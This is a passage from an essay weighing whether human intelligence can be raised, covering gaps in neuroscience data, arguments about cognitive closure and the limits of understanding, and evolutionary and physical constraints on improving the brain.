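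The common variants tend to lie in genes that help form neurons, connect them or insulate nerve fibres. That narrows the search, but Deary and colleagues still call the gap between genes and test scores "massive".

### Why the facts are missing

Much of this ignorance is due mainly to a lack of tools and data, rather than a lack of intelligence. Hospitals began using magnetic resonance scanners only in the 1980s, and most studies of white matter in living people date from the past twenty years or so. The genetic work needed cheap DNA tests and hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Even the cleverest researchers could not have found 620 tiny effects in data from the 3,000 people available in 2011, because chance differences between people would have swamped them.

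Scanners are also still crude. Buchanan and colleagues used images made up of cubes one or two millimetres wide. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons and many millions of connections, and the scanner averages over all of them.

The laws of physics might limit how much instruments for studying the brain can improve. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries imagines that explaining behaviour requires recording a large share of a person's neurons at once while stimulating many others, and that only light is precise enough to do this. Brain tissue scatters light, so signals from so many cells would probably blur together. More light would produce more heat, which can make neurons fire or fall silent, changing the activity scientists want to observe. Inserting lenses to reach deeper parts of the brain would destroy many neurons.

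If Humphries is right, some of the books in the imagined library could never be written, and the knowledge limit would be permanent. But his example assumes that light is the only suitable method and that the explanation requires recording so many neurons at once. Doctors did not need to record any neurons to discover that levodopa works. Humphries himself thinks that scientists may learn to repair the brain by predicting how it will respond, without fully understanding it.

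Experiments on the human brain are also hard to do. Surgeons open a living person's skull only to treat a disease or injury, and researchers can learn only what the treatment leaves room for. They may not damage or rewire a healthy brain as an experiment. Strokes and injuries offer some evidence, but they usually harm both neurons and the fibres between them, so it is hard to tell which loss mattered, and they show only how to make a brain worse. Researchers have more freedom with animals, but can't test them on abilities that require language, such as vocabulary. When a treatment is given in infancy, researchers must also wait twenty years for the results.

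Few people have tried to raise intelligence. Haier complained in 2014 that psychologists and many funding agencies were indifferent or hostile even to studying it. One reason for the hostility is that Francis Galton, who suggested in the nineteenth century that mental ability was partly inherited, also founded the eugenics movement. Companies also have little commercial incentive to spend ten years testing a drug to raise intelligence in healthy people, because medicines regulators approve drugs for diseases.

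### The example of heredity

Other subjects have looked hopeless until someone discovered the right facts, which is some reason for hope. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars were made of. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to identify the chemical elements in a star from the colours of its light.

Heredity is the closer comparison. Charles Darwin could not explain how parents passed on their traits, and in 1868 he suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. He was wrong, but the scientists who worked out heredity and learned to engineer it did not need to be cleverer than he was. Gregor Mendel had already published his counts of peas in 1866. One set of crosses gave 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, almost three to one, a ratio that made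 sense if plants inherited traits as separate units. Biologists overlooked the paper until 1900. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed that the units were made of DNA, and in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

Examples like these are easy to choose in hindsight. Other problems have remained unsolved even when the relevant facts were known. Meteorologists have known the equations that govern moving air since the nineteenth century, but they still cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day two months from now. So it matters why scientists were able to explain heredity, and whether the brain is similar.

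Mendel studied traits that each depended on one gene with a large effect, so he could see the pattern of inheritance in simple counts, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with small effects. Geneticists could also experiment freely on organisms that breed fast. Peas grow in a season, fruit flies in about ten days and some bacteria in half an hour. Researchers who study human intelligence can't experiment freely on people, who also breed far more slowly.

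The brain does partly share a third advantage. DNA works in much the same way in all living things, so what biologists learned from bacteria also applied to people. Neurons are similar across species too. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse in 1952 by studying squid, and their account also fits human neurons. But this similarity helps more in explaining how brains work in general than in explaining why one person reasons better than another.

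Finally, the structure of DNA was simple enough that Watson and Crick saw at once how it might copy itself. Nobody knows whether the brain has a comparably simple feature that would explain how it works. Even in genetics, researchers explained simple traits first, such as those Mendel studied in peas. Height and intelligence are also partly inherited, but more than seventy years after the discovery of the double helix, geneticists still cannot explain how most of the relevant variants affect either. Raising intelligence looks more like the problem of explaining these complex traits than the simple ones.

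### Whether neuroscience has already had its chance

Yarkoni points out that scientists have studied the brain for more than a century and that tens of thousands of very able people now work on it. A sceptic might argue that if missing knowledge were the obstacle, so much new knowledge should have produced at least a modest gain in the intelligence of healthy adults, but it has produced almost none.

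Defenders can correctly reply that hardly any of this work aimed at enhancement, but lack of effort cannot fully explain the slow progress with the brain. Alzheimer's disease has attracted the money and attention that enhancement never had, yet the drugs that regulators approved for it in the early 2020s only slow the decline.

A better reply is that knowledge may be of little practical use until it is nearly complete. To design a treatment, researchers need to know how a molecule affects cells, how those cells affect circuits, and how the circuits affect reasoning, and a gap at any one step can make the rest of the knowledge useless. Scientists first made insulin in bacteria 112 years after Mendel's paper, and for most of that time genetics was of little use to medicine.

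This reply could be used to excuse failure indefinitely, so it needs to be backed by signs of progress. One sign would be better prediction, and prediction has improved somewhat. Polygenic scores for intelligence had almost no predictive value in 2011 and now account for up to a tenth of the differences between people. But the gains are slowing. When van den Berg and colleagues enlarged their main sample from about 283,000 people to 455,000, accuracy rose by only about 15 percent. Another sign would be a treatment that was designed from a known mechanism and worked in healthy animals. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues altered mice to make more of one part of a receptor that neurons use in forming memories, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. This supports the knowledge view, though improving memory in mice falls far short of raising g in people.

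### Whether g has a single cause

Another objection is that there may be no single explanation of intelligence to discover. Yarkoni argues that attempts to explain g end in one of three ways. Some only rename it, for instance as the ability to control attention, which itself needs explaining. Some find a real mechanism that accounts for a small part of the differences in g between people. The rest produce a list of hundreds or thousands of influences with no obvious connection. He thinks the list is the true answer, in line with Thomson's account of g as the product of many separate mechanisms.

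A simple example shows how this works. Suppose the brain has 1,000 independent mechanisms of equal importance, and each mental test draws on 300 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 90, since 300 × 300 / 1,000 = 90. The correlation between them will be the shared part divided by the total:

r = 90 / 300 = 0.30

*Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) reports the same average correlation between different mental abilities. With twenty such tests, the largest common factor would account for about a third of the differences in scores, not far below the 40 percent researchers usually find. So test scores could look much as they do even if nothing in the brain corresponded to g.

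Genetic research seems at first to favour a single cause, because genetic variants that affect one ability tend to affect others too. Plomin and Deary put the genetic correlation between abilities at 0.60 or higher, twice the correlation between the scores themselves. Deary and colleagues describe a study of seven tests in which one common factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic differences. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* describes the influence of this genetic factor as pervasive and recommends controlling for it before studying any particular ability.

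These results rule out separate genes for each ability, but they are compatible with Thomson's theory. If each test in the example drew on 600 mechanisms instead of 300, the genetic correlation would be 0.60 without any common cause. Measurement error and differences in experience could then lower the correlation between scores to 0.30. A genetic variant that slightly changes the connections between neurons throughout the brain would also affect many mechanisms at once. Both explanations fit the current evidence, and the many variants and brain regions involved make a single dominant cause unlikely.

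Many small causes make intelligence harder to raise than one large cause would, but they do not refute the knowledge view. Present researchers could still pass the library test if the library listed every cause, the size of its effect and how it combines with the others. That list would be hard to compile. By the formula for trial sizes given earlier, a trial needs about 3,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a treatment that adds one IQ point. A gain of thirty points would take thirty such treatments, provided that their effects added up. Polygenic scores avoid part of this work because they can predict intelligence without explaining how it arises.

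## The view that human minds are too limited

Some writers think the real obstacle is that people are not clever enough to work out how to improve the brain. Even a complete list of the causes of intelligence would be useless to people who could not make sense of it. One logical argument for this view is that no brain can be complex enough to understand itself. Another is that other animals plainly cannot understand some things, so people must have blind spots too. A more practical worry is that people can keep very little in mind at once.

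### A brain too simple to understand itself

The logical argument is best known as a witty saying that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (*Modern Adage*, 2016) found the earliest printed version in a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited it to his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, and dated it to about 1938.

To treat the saying as a proof, let C be the complexity of a brain, and U(C) the complexity of the most complicated thing that such a brain can understand. The saying then claims:

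U(C) < C, for every C

The saying implies that a brain's ability to understand always lags behind its complexity, but it gives no reason to believe this. If understanding grew faster than complexity, a complex enough brain could understand itself.

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anything that sorts objects into classes must be more complex than the objects it sorts, so a brain can never fully explain itself. The blog post *Cognitive Closure* (2008) links Pugh's saying to Hayek, who thought it was a logical contradiction for a mind to explain itself. The neuroscientist Pieter Goltstein of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence mentioned a similar argument in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), which collects the views of 12 researchers.

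Hayek's argument holds if explaining a brain means copying it in full. A brain that had to track the state of each of its roughly 86 billion neurons would have no capacity left for any other thought. But explanations leave out detail. A large salt crystal, for example, contains far more atoms than a brain has neurons, yet it is easy to describe because the same small cube of sodium and chlorine repeats throughout.

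The brain is much less regular than salt, but it also grows from a fairly short set of instructions. The human genome has about three billion letters and would fit in less than a gigabyte. Listing which neurons are joined by each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take several hundred terabytes, about half a million times as much. A description of how to build a brain can therefore be far shorter than a description of the finished brain. However, the genome does not explain how the brain works, and it needs a living cell and years of experience to produce an adult mind.

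A system can also contain a description of itself without contradiction. Programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text, and cells carry the instructions for making more cells.

People also don't have to do all the work alone or in their heads, and they can study someone else's brain instead of their own, so Pugh's saying applies at most to one person working without help.

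A modest version of this view still stands, and Hayek himself accepted it. He thought people could explain the general principles on which the brain works, but not every detail of what a particular brain does. Emily Murphy, a law professor who took part in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's survey, likewise doubted that any single human brain could understand something so complex. She asked how researchers could express their shared knowledge in a form people could understand. This difficulty is real, and it arises with simpler things too. When neuroscientists tried their usual methods on a computer chip far simpler than any brain, they could not work out how it processed information. But people can build working airliners even though no engineer knows every part of one.

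### What the limits of animals show about people

The best-known case for cognitive closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind closed to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. An armadillo, for example, is closed to elementary arithmetic, because no amount of time or evidence would help it understand. Human brains also evolved, so McGinn thinks people should expect there to be things they cannot understand either. He builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they will never solve.

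John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, writes that chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. He rejects the argument that people are limited in much the same way. According to that argument, children learn quickly in set phases, as they do with language, and then settle into a fairly fixed adult understanding, and no human has ever used each gain in intelligence to produce a larger one. Hall admits, however, that nobody can point to a mind that has improved itself without limit.

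The comparison with animals shows that an evolved mind can have permanent limits, but not where human limits lie or that they prevent people from raising intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the comparison failed altogether, because other animals cannot understand the questions. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, illustrates Dennett's objection with a dog, which will never find out whether there is a largest prime number but will never wonder about it either. People can ask how to raise intelligence, break the question into parts and refine it as they learn more.

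McGinn anticipated a similar objection. He points out that a mind might recognise a problem without being able to form the concepts needed to solve it, as children often do for a while. That seems right, so being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it. But people have made partial progress in understanding intelligence, whereas an armadillo makes none with arithmetic. For example, researchers know that iodine deficiency lowers intelligence, and they have found hundreds of genetic variants associated with it.

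It is also hard to judge what a species can understand from what it has understood so far. Boudry imagines alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and finding people without writing, mathematics or telescopes. The visitors might reasonably have concluded that these people would never learn about bacteria or curved space. Humans have since learned about both, and as far as anyone can tell, their brains are much the same as they were then.

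### Consciousness and intelligence are different problems

McGinn's main argument is about consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why it produces experiences. People could look for that property by examining their own experiences or by studying the brain. Examining an experience such as pain reveals what it feels like, but not how it depends on neurons. Studying the brain reveals spatial features, such as the shape of a cell, and McGinn thinks nothing of that kind could explain an experience.

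Scientists discover things they cannot see, such as atoms, by working out what would best explain their observations. McGinn replies that they infer only what the observations require. Observations of the brain are physical, and he holds that everything physical has a purely physical explanation. He therefore concludes that this method will never lead to the property that explains consciousness.

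Even if McGinn is right at every step, people could still find out how to raise intelligence. They would need to explain how quickly people learn, how much they remember and which problems they solve, all of which can be observed. By McGinn's own principle, these have a physical explanation of the kind that science can look for. A researcher could discover a treatment that improves reasoning without knowing why reasoning feels like anything. Doctors have used anaesthetics to switch off consciousness since the 1840s without having solved McGinn's problem.

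McGinn also thinks that a large increase in general intelligence would not help people understand consciousness. People with much bigger frontal lobes would be just as baffled, he writes, so long as they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If that kind of closure applied to raising intelligence, today's scientists would fail the library test, and the abler minds would fail the other imagined test.

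Some philosophers doubt that McGinn has shown closure even for consciousness. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn mostly shows how baffling a physical explanation of experience would be, and a theory can be both baffling and correct. Quantum mechanics, for example, describes particles that are in some sense in two places at once. Hardly anyone can picture this, but physicists use the equations to make very accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails, and they say they have not proved that human minds can understand everything.

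The mystery Chomsky suspects, the creative use of language, is closer to intelligence. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he stresses that people constantly say new things that suit their situation but are not caused by it. An essay in *Inference* reports considerable progress in understanding the language system inside the head, but calls the free and creative use of that system a mystery. It quotes the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who compare their knowledge of voluntary movement to knowing something about a puppet and its strings but nothing about the puppeteer's mind.

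Having new ideas is a large part of being intelligent, so this worry is harder to set aside than McGinn's. But raising intelligence may require only knowledge of the strings. If people could hold twice as much in mind, they would probably have better ideas, even if nobody could explain why someone had a particular idea at a particular time.

The astronomer Martin Rees expects a limit for a different reason. In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he argues that living things are harder to understand than stars because they have intricate structure at every scale. He notes that scientists can interpret a collision of black holes more than a billion light years away but have made little progress in treating the common cold. He suspects brains will be among the first things that humans prove unable to understand.

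Rees calls this a hunch, and his example doesn't really support it. Colds are hard to prevent because well over a hundred different viruses cause them, and a vaccine against one would do little against the rest. People can understand the idea of a vaccine that prevents colds, but complexity can make progress slow and expensive even when a subject is understandable.

### How much fits in one head

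The practical argument holds even if no truth is permanently out of reach. Yarkoni finds it easy to believe that knowledge of the brain is growing by 3.5 percent a year, the rate his 200-year estimate requires. But he expects future neuroscientists to be about as intelligent as present ones, so he doubts that each of them will understand much more. He predicts that a neuroscientist who is asked in 2118 whether they personally understand the brain will laugh, just as one would today.

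Yarkoni thinks the limits of human minds already lead scientists to chase questions that they have collectively answered. His example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people let their minds wander. Researchers know that it is active when people remember their past, imagine their future or think about themselves, yet most who study it would say that nobody understands what it does. Yarkoni thinks they want one simple explanation, which probably doesn't exist. The network may just be what appears when many smaller systems happen to be active together.

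He ends with an imaginary conversation between a neuroscientist and a far more intelligent machine of the late 23rd century. The neuroscientist keeps asking what core principle makes the machine intelligent. The machine eventually tells him that he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once to understand the answer.

People can consider only a few things at once. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people could hold about seven items in mind, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that the number is closer to four when they cannot rehearse the items or group them together. Reasoning may be even more limited than memory. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each factor depended on all the others. Accuracy fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and with five, people did no better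 than chance.

Practice can get around this limit to some extent. In a study published in 1980, a student spent more than 230 hours learning to remember strings of digits, partly by treating them as running times. The number he could repeat rose from seven to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. He had learned to pack more into each item without increasing the number of items he could hold. Scientists do something similar when they learn to think of a whole brain circuit as a single item.

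This works less well when the details of every part matter. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that intelligence depends on 1,000 mechanisms, and that the effect of changing one depends on the state of each of the others. The number of pairs to consider is:

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

Nobody could think about half a million interactions at once, but a computer can store and search them easily. Boudry makes the same point about the climate. No scientist can picture all the processes that drive it, so scientists build mathematical models and let computers do the calculations.

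Computers are good at storing and combining facts, but someone still has to see which facts are worth combining. Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, published an example in 1986. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Another reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. Researchers in each field had overlooked the other field's papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

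This is good evidence that people can have the facts in print and still miss what follows from them. The journals may contain the material for similar discoveries about intelligence, which the abler researchers in the imagined test might make. But Swanson made his with an unusual search method that did not require extraordinary intelligence, and he could teach it to others and partly automate it. His example supports the view that the limits of individual minds hold back progress, and also the view that better tools can help overcome those limits.

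Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a problem permanently unsolvable should show that no possible combination of such tools would help. That is a fair demand of McGinn, but it doesn't answer Yarkoni's worry about what each person can do with the knowledge. Boudry also suggests that people might reach the limits of inquiry by gradually slowing down, without ever coming to a definite stop. Researchers who must learn more and more before they can add anything may already be slowing down.

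### Whether people can understand anything at all

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, does not believe that human minds are too limited. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that with enough time and memory they could in principle understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch relies partly on a result from the theory of computing. Some machines are universal, meaning they can run any program that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also follow any program step by step. If understanding is a kind of computation, no mind could understand something that people could never work through.

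Rees objects that being able to compute something is different from comprehending it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a very short rule:

z → z² + c

To test whether a number c belongs to the set, a computer starts with z = 0 and applies the rule repeatedly. If the results stay within some limit, c is in the set. The rule takes a few minutes to learn, but nobody could visualise the shape from it the way they can visualise a square.

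Being unable to visualise a shape may not matter much, since people can plot it on a screen and study it there. But universality, the ability in principle to carry out any computation, has another weakness as a reason for optimism, which is that following a program is much easier than inventing one. A patient clerk could carry out every step of a program for designing a better brain, but somebody would have to write the program first.

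Time is also a serious constraint. If imitating one second of a brain's activity took 10¹⁵ simple steps, a plausible rough figure, a person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years. Even if Deutsch is completely right about what people can eventually understand, we could infer almost nothing from that about what they can understand soon enough to be useful.

### Hall's case for the scientific community

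Hall thinks the scientific community is the best candidate for universality, by which he means a level of ability at which a mind or machine can keep improving itself without limit. He considers the objection that every learner needs some bias, or built-in expectation about what the world is like. Strong expectations make learning faster but also make it easier to get stuck on a wrong idea.

A community can escape this trap more easily than one person can, because its members have different expectations. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, most geologists rejected the idea. Geologists accepted it in the 1960s because of the evidence, long after he had died. A scientific community also outlasts its members, and its records hold far more than any of them can remember. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can eventually learn, and concludes that universality is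 possible.

That conclusion goes further than his evidence. A few centuries of progress show that a scientific community can learn far more than any one member, but not that it could learn everything. Nobody has yet seen a scientific community increase the intelligence of its own members. Putting many minds together is also not enough, since a million chimpanzees could not do physics. The members must already be able to teach, keep records and spot each other's mistakes.

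Hall also argues that only a general and unlimited ability to learn could explain why modern humans did so much better than chimpanzees and Neanderthals. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than people today, but by his account their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. But modern humans also spent nearly all of their roughly 300,000 years without farming or writing. If their brains could learn without limit all along, something else must have held them back, probably small populations and a lack of accumulated knowledge. These could also explain much of the Neanderthals' slow progress.

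Hall suggests that the average person may fall just below universality, while the ablest people are above it. His evidence is that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and that roughly 1 percent of people become scientists or engineers, two figures he thinks agree.

The share of people who are scientists and the share who score 140 or more on IQ tests agree only roughly. About 0.4 percent of people score 140 or more, and the top 1 percent begins at about 135. The figure of 140 comes from a website's list of IQ scores. Hall also has to assume that the number of scientists who score below the top 1 percent is about equal to the number of people in the top 1 percent who do other work. Even a perfect match would prove little, because the number of scientists depends on how many scientific jobs a country pays for. That number grew enormously during the twentieth century, and the threshold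 for unlimited understanding is unlikely to have moved with it.

Tests of scientists also count against a sharp cut-off at 140. In 1967 Gibson and Light reported the IQ scores of 148 scientists at Cambridge University, which averaged about 126 and went as low as about 110. Hall acknowledges that IQ tests don't directly measure the ability to innovate, so these scores can't rule out some other kind of threshold. But nobody has found one, and Hall's ideas about which machines could improve themselves depend on there being one.

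Hall adds that Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took. That may be true, but understanding a discovery takes less ability than making it. Many ordinary students now learn calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each had to invent. To succeed, a community needs a few people who can make the discoveries and enough others who can check and use them. So even if the average person fell short of Hall's threshold, that would not show that people as a whole are unable to improve intelligence.

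### The odds of complete understanding

Mark Humphries tries to combine several of these doubts in his essay for The Transmitter. For neuroscience to end in a complete understanding of the brain, he reasons, there must be a finite amount to know, scientists must be able to get at it, and they must be able to understand it. He multiplies the probabilities:

P(complete understanding) = P(finite) × P(accessible) × P(understandable)

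If each of the three conditions has a probability of 0.79, complete understanding has a probability of about 0.49, slightly less likely than not, even though each condition on its own would probably hold.

Multiplying the figures assumes that the conditions are independent, so that learning one holds would not change the odds of the others. Humphries does not mention this assumption, and it is doubtful. If the brain ran on a small number of principles, scientists would be more likely both to find them and to understand them. With 0.79 for each condition, the probability that all the conditions hold could be as high as 0.79, if they always held or failed together, or as low as 0.37, if no two ever failed at once. Humphries chose 0.79 to illustrate how probabilities combine, so none of these results is an estimate of the real odds.

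Only the last of Humphries's three conditions is about the limits of human minds. He also doubts that knowledge is finite, drawing on Deutsch's argument that every good explanation raises new questions. Neuroscience may therefore never be finished, but physics isn't finished either, and engineers have used it to build most modern technology.

Most of the neuroscientists who answered the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's question also doubted that anyone would ever understand the brain completely. They mainly blamed its complexity and the way each answer leads to more questions, and few mentioned the limits of human intelligence. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics thought the chance of complete understanding was essentially zero. He still hoped researchers would learn enough to design better psychiatric treatments in the medium term, because a useful treatment does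 not require a perfect model of the brain.

Raising intelligence, like treating an illness, does not require a perfect model of the brain, though it may be harder. Doctors can compare a sick brain with healthy ones to see what has gone wrong. Researchers who wanted to make an average person brilliant could study brilliant people, but those who wanted to exceed the most intelligent people alive would have no example to study.

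## The view that the evolved brain resists improvement

The main obstacle may instead be the brain itself, if evolution has left little to improve. Natural selection has been reshaping nervous systems for more than 500 million years, while most trials of drugs and brain training date from the last few decades. It would be surprising if a simple pill improved on the result.

Some people hold that any gain in a biological ability must come at the expense of another, or evolution would already have made the change. mariven's *What is Algernon's Law?* describes this as the strict version of the law, which is named after *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story of a mouse and a man whose surgically increased intelligence does not last. The strict version is too strong, because evolution can miss beneficial changes.

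### Improvements that evolution would miss

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) replaced the law with the evolutionary optimality challenge. Under this challenge, a proposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback if nobody can explain why evolution has not already made it. A good explanation may be that conditions have changed since the trait evolved, that people want something natural selection does not favour, or that evolution was unable to make the change.

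Brain size is one example of a trait that evolved under conditions that have since changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. In a newborn, it uses about 60 percent. A forager with a larger brain had to find more food, and a baby with a larger head was more likely to get stuck in the birth canal. Plentiful food and Caesarean births have made both problems much less serious. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) therefore think people might benefit from a treatment that made the brain grow slightly more in the womb or for slightly longer in infancy.

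A brain 10 percent larger would use only about 30 more calories a day, less than half a slice of bread. The gain in intelligence might also be small. Ten percent is roughly one standard deviation of brain volume, and volume correlates with g at 0.276, so the increase would add about four IQ points even if the correlation were entirely due to the effect of size on g.

People also use their brains differently now. Noticing movement at the edge of his vision helped a hunter, but it distracts an accountant who has to look at a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a brain with more tissue for handling symbols and less for smell or navigation might suit modern life better.

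People may also want traits that natural selection did not favour, because selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, whether or not they make anyone cleverer. If a pill improved long-term memory, Bostrom and colleagues would ask why a better memory might have left a forager with fewer descendants. If the reason was that people with excellent memories were less interested in having children, some users might not mind. If nobody could think of a reason, the drawback might be something worse, such as an illness that takes years to appear. The mice that Joe Tsien's team engineered to learn faster also became more sensitive to pain.

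Finally, evolution can't make some changes at all. No animal could grow a silicon chip. Other changes need several mutations that do harm separately and help only together. Each child has about 70 new mutations, and each of the genome's three billion letters can change in three ways, which makes nine billion possible single changes. In a population with 10,000 births per generation, the number of generations needed to produce that many mutations is:

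9,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 70) ≈ 13,000

That is about 320,000 years, roughly the age of our species. Early humans therefore probably produced a large share of the possible single changes, but only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. A genetic engineer could make both changes in a pair at once.

Even a useful mutation takes a long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant with a 0.1 percent advantage needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. Some improvements may therefore not have had time to become common.

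Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that this approach assumes evolution is a better designer than it is. Bostrom and colleagues replied that overrating evolution would only make them too cautious: they would reject some good treatments, but could have more confidence in those they accepted. This caution is reasonable for a doctor deciding what to try, but less helpful in deciding whether anyone can raise intelligence, because there a wrongly rejected treatment is as misleading as a wrongly accepted one. Explanations based on life on the savannah are also easy to invent and hard to test, so a plausible one is at best a reason to run a trial.

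### Trade-offs between mental abilities

Psychologists can look for trade-offs in people alive today. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that having more of a mental ability is often no better than having less. Their clearest example is attention.

Their model of attention works like picking berries. The longer someone stays at one bush, the slower the picking becomes, but walking to another bush takes time. If F(t) is the amount picked after t minutes and T is the length of the walk, the best time to leave, t*, satisfies:

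F′(t*) = F(t*) / (t* + T)

The best time to leave is when the current rate of picking falls to the average rate for the whole trip, including the walk. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with the curve F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t). If the walk takes five minutes, the best stay is about 2.9 minutes. Leaving after one minute would lower the overall rate of gathering by 28 percent, and staying for ten would lower it by 36 percent.

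On this view, a drug that makes people persist longer should help those who give up too soon and harm those who already persist for about the right time. Trials of stimulants broadly fit this prediction, since the drugs mostly help people who start with low scores. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Hills gives the example of drivers, who must keep moving their attention to whatever matters at the moment and will have problems if it stays on a shiny billboard.

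But the right amount of persistence depends on the task. If the walk between bushes took 20 minutes, the best time to spend at each bush would rise to 4.6 minutes. A mathematician who needs an hour to get back into a proof after an interruption might do well to persist longer than a forager did.

Improving one ability can also harm another. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for many years, had a memory with no obvious limit, but he found faces hard to remember because he noticed every change of expression. Hills and Hertwig also cite a theory that natural selection raised the average intelligence of Ashkenazi Jews and, as a side effect, made inherited nerve diseases such as Tay-Sachs more common. This is weak evidence, because the Ashkenazi population descends from a small number of founders, so chance could explain why the diseases are common,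 and no good study has shown that healthy carriers of the disease genes are more intelligent.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the pattern behind g. If mental abilities mainly traded off against one another, the opposite would be true. Trade-offs could still exist, though. Richer families tend to spend more on both houses and cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. People may likewise differ in their overall mental resources, such as how many neurons they have or how well the neurons connect.

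Hills thinks trade-offs make a general "supermind" unlikely. But general intelligence seems more like the total resources a brain has than the way it divides them. Having more resources would have drawbacks, such as needing more food or making birth harder, but it would not have to make anyone worse at recognising faces.

### What physics allows

Even with unlimited food, physics would make it harder and harder to improve a brain made of neurons. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes several of the difficulties. In a larger brain, signals have further to travel along axons, the fibres that carry them between neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 percent. The extra wiring also takes up space, which pushes the neurons further apart.

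Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would also be noisier. A neuron signals by opening and closing tiny valves called ion channels, which random heat can also open. A large axon has so many channels that one false opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues calculated that axons become impossibly noisy when they are about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

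Laughlin doubts that there is a fixed maximum for brains and expects diminishing returns instead. Evolution has also made some brains much more compact without new materials. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates neuron size hardly changes. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human has in 1.4 kilograms.

These limits are weak evidence about whether an average person could be more intelligent. People with IQs of 85 and 145 have the same kinds of neurons, with the same noisy channels. The difference between them must come from how many neurons they have, how those neurons connect, or how well they work. In small studies from 2009, people with more direct connections between distant brain regions tended to score higher. Such connections use a lot of energy, but a well-fed person can easily supply it.

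### How well the parts fit together

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that improving the brain is hard because each part evolved to work with all the others as they are now. Even enlarging the frontal lobes, which grew so much during human evolution, might not help. Larger lobes would send stronger signals to regions adapted to weaker ones, and nobody knows how those regions would respond.

His example is Williams syndrome, which occurs when a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People with the syndrome are often very sociable and talkative, but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon noted that the back of their brain is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are largely spared. He suggested that frontal signals, including some social emotions, therefore have too much influence. This is possible, but the missing stretch contains more than 20 genes, and some of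 them may affect sociability directly.

Yudkowsky also expects the danger to grow with each change. If every change had a 90 percent chance of leaving the rest of the brain in working order, the chance that ten changes would all do so is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

He thinks the true odds would get worse with each change, because a brain that has already absorbed several would be less able to absorb another. Some of the damage, such as psychosis or a gradual shift in what a person cares about, might take years to notice.

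But brains can adapt to some very large changes if these happen early enough. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to walk and talk. Growth also tends to keep the parts in proportion. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared 131 mammal species and found that most parts of the brain become larger together in a predictable way. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against enlarging one region in an adult than against slightly changing how the whole brain grows before birth.

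He did not think improvement was impossible. He imagined an artificial intelligence capable enough to change one part of a brain while adjusting everything that depends on it. If that could work, limited human ability would be part of the obstacle.

### A memory drug put to the challenge

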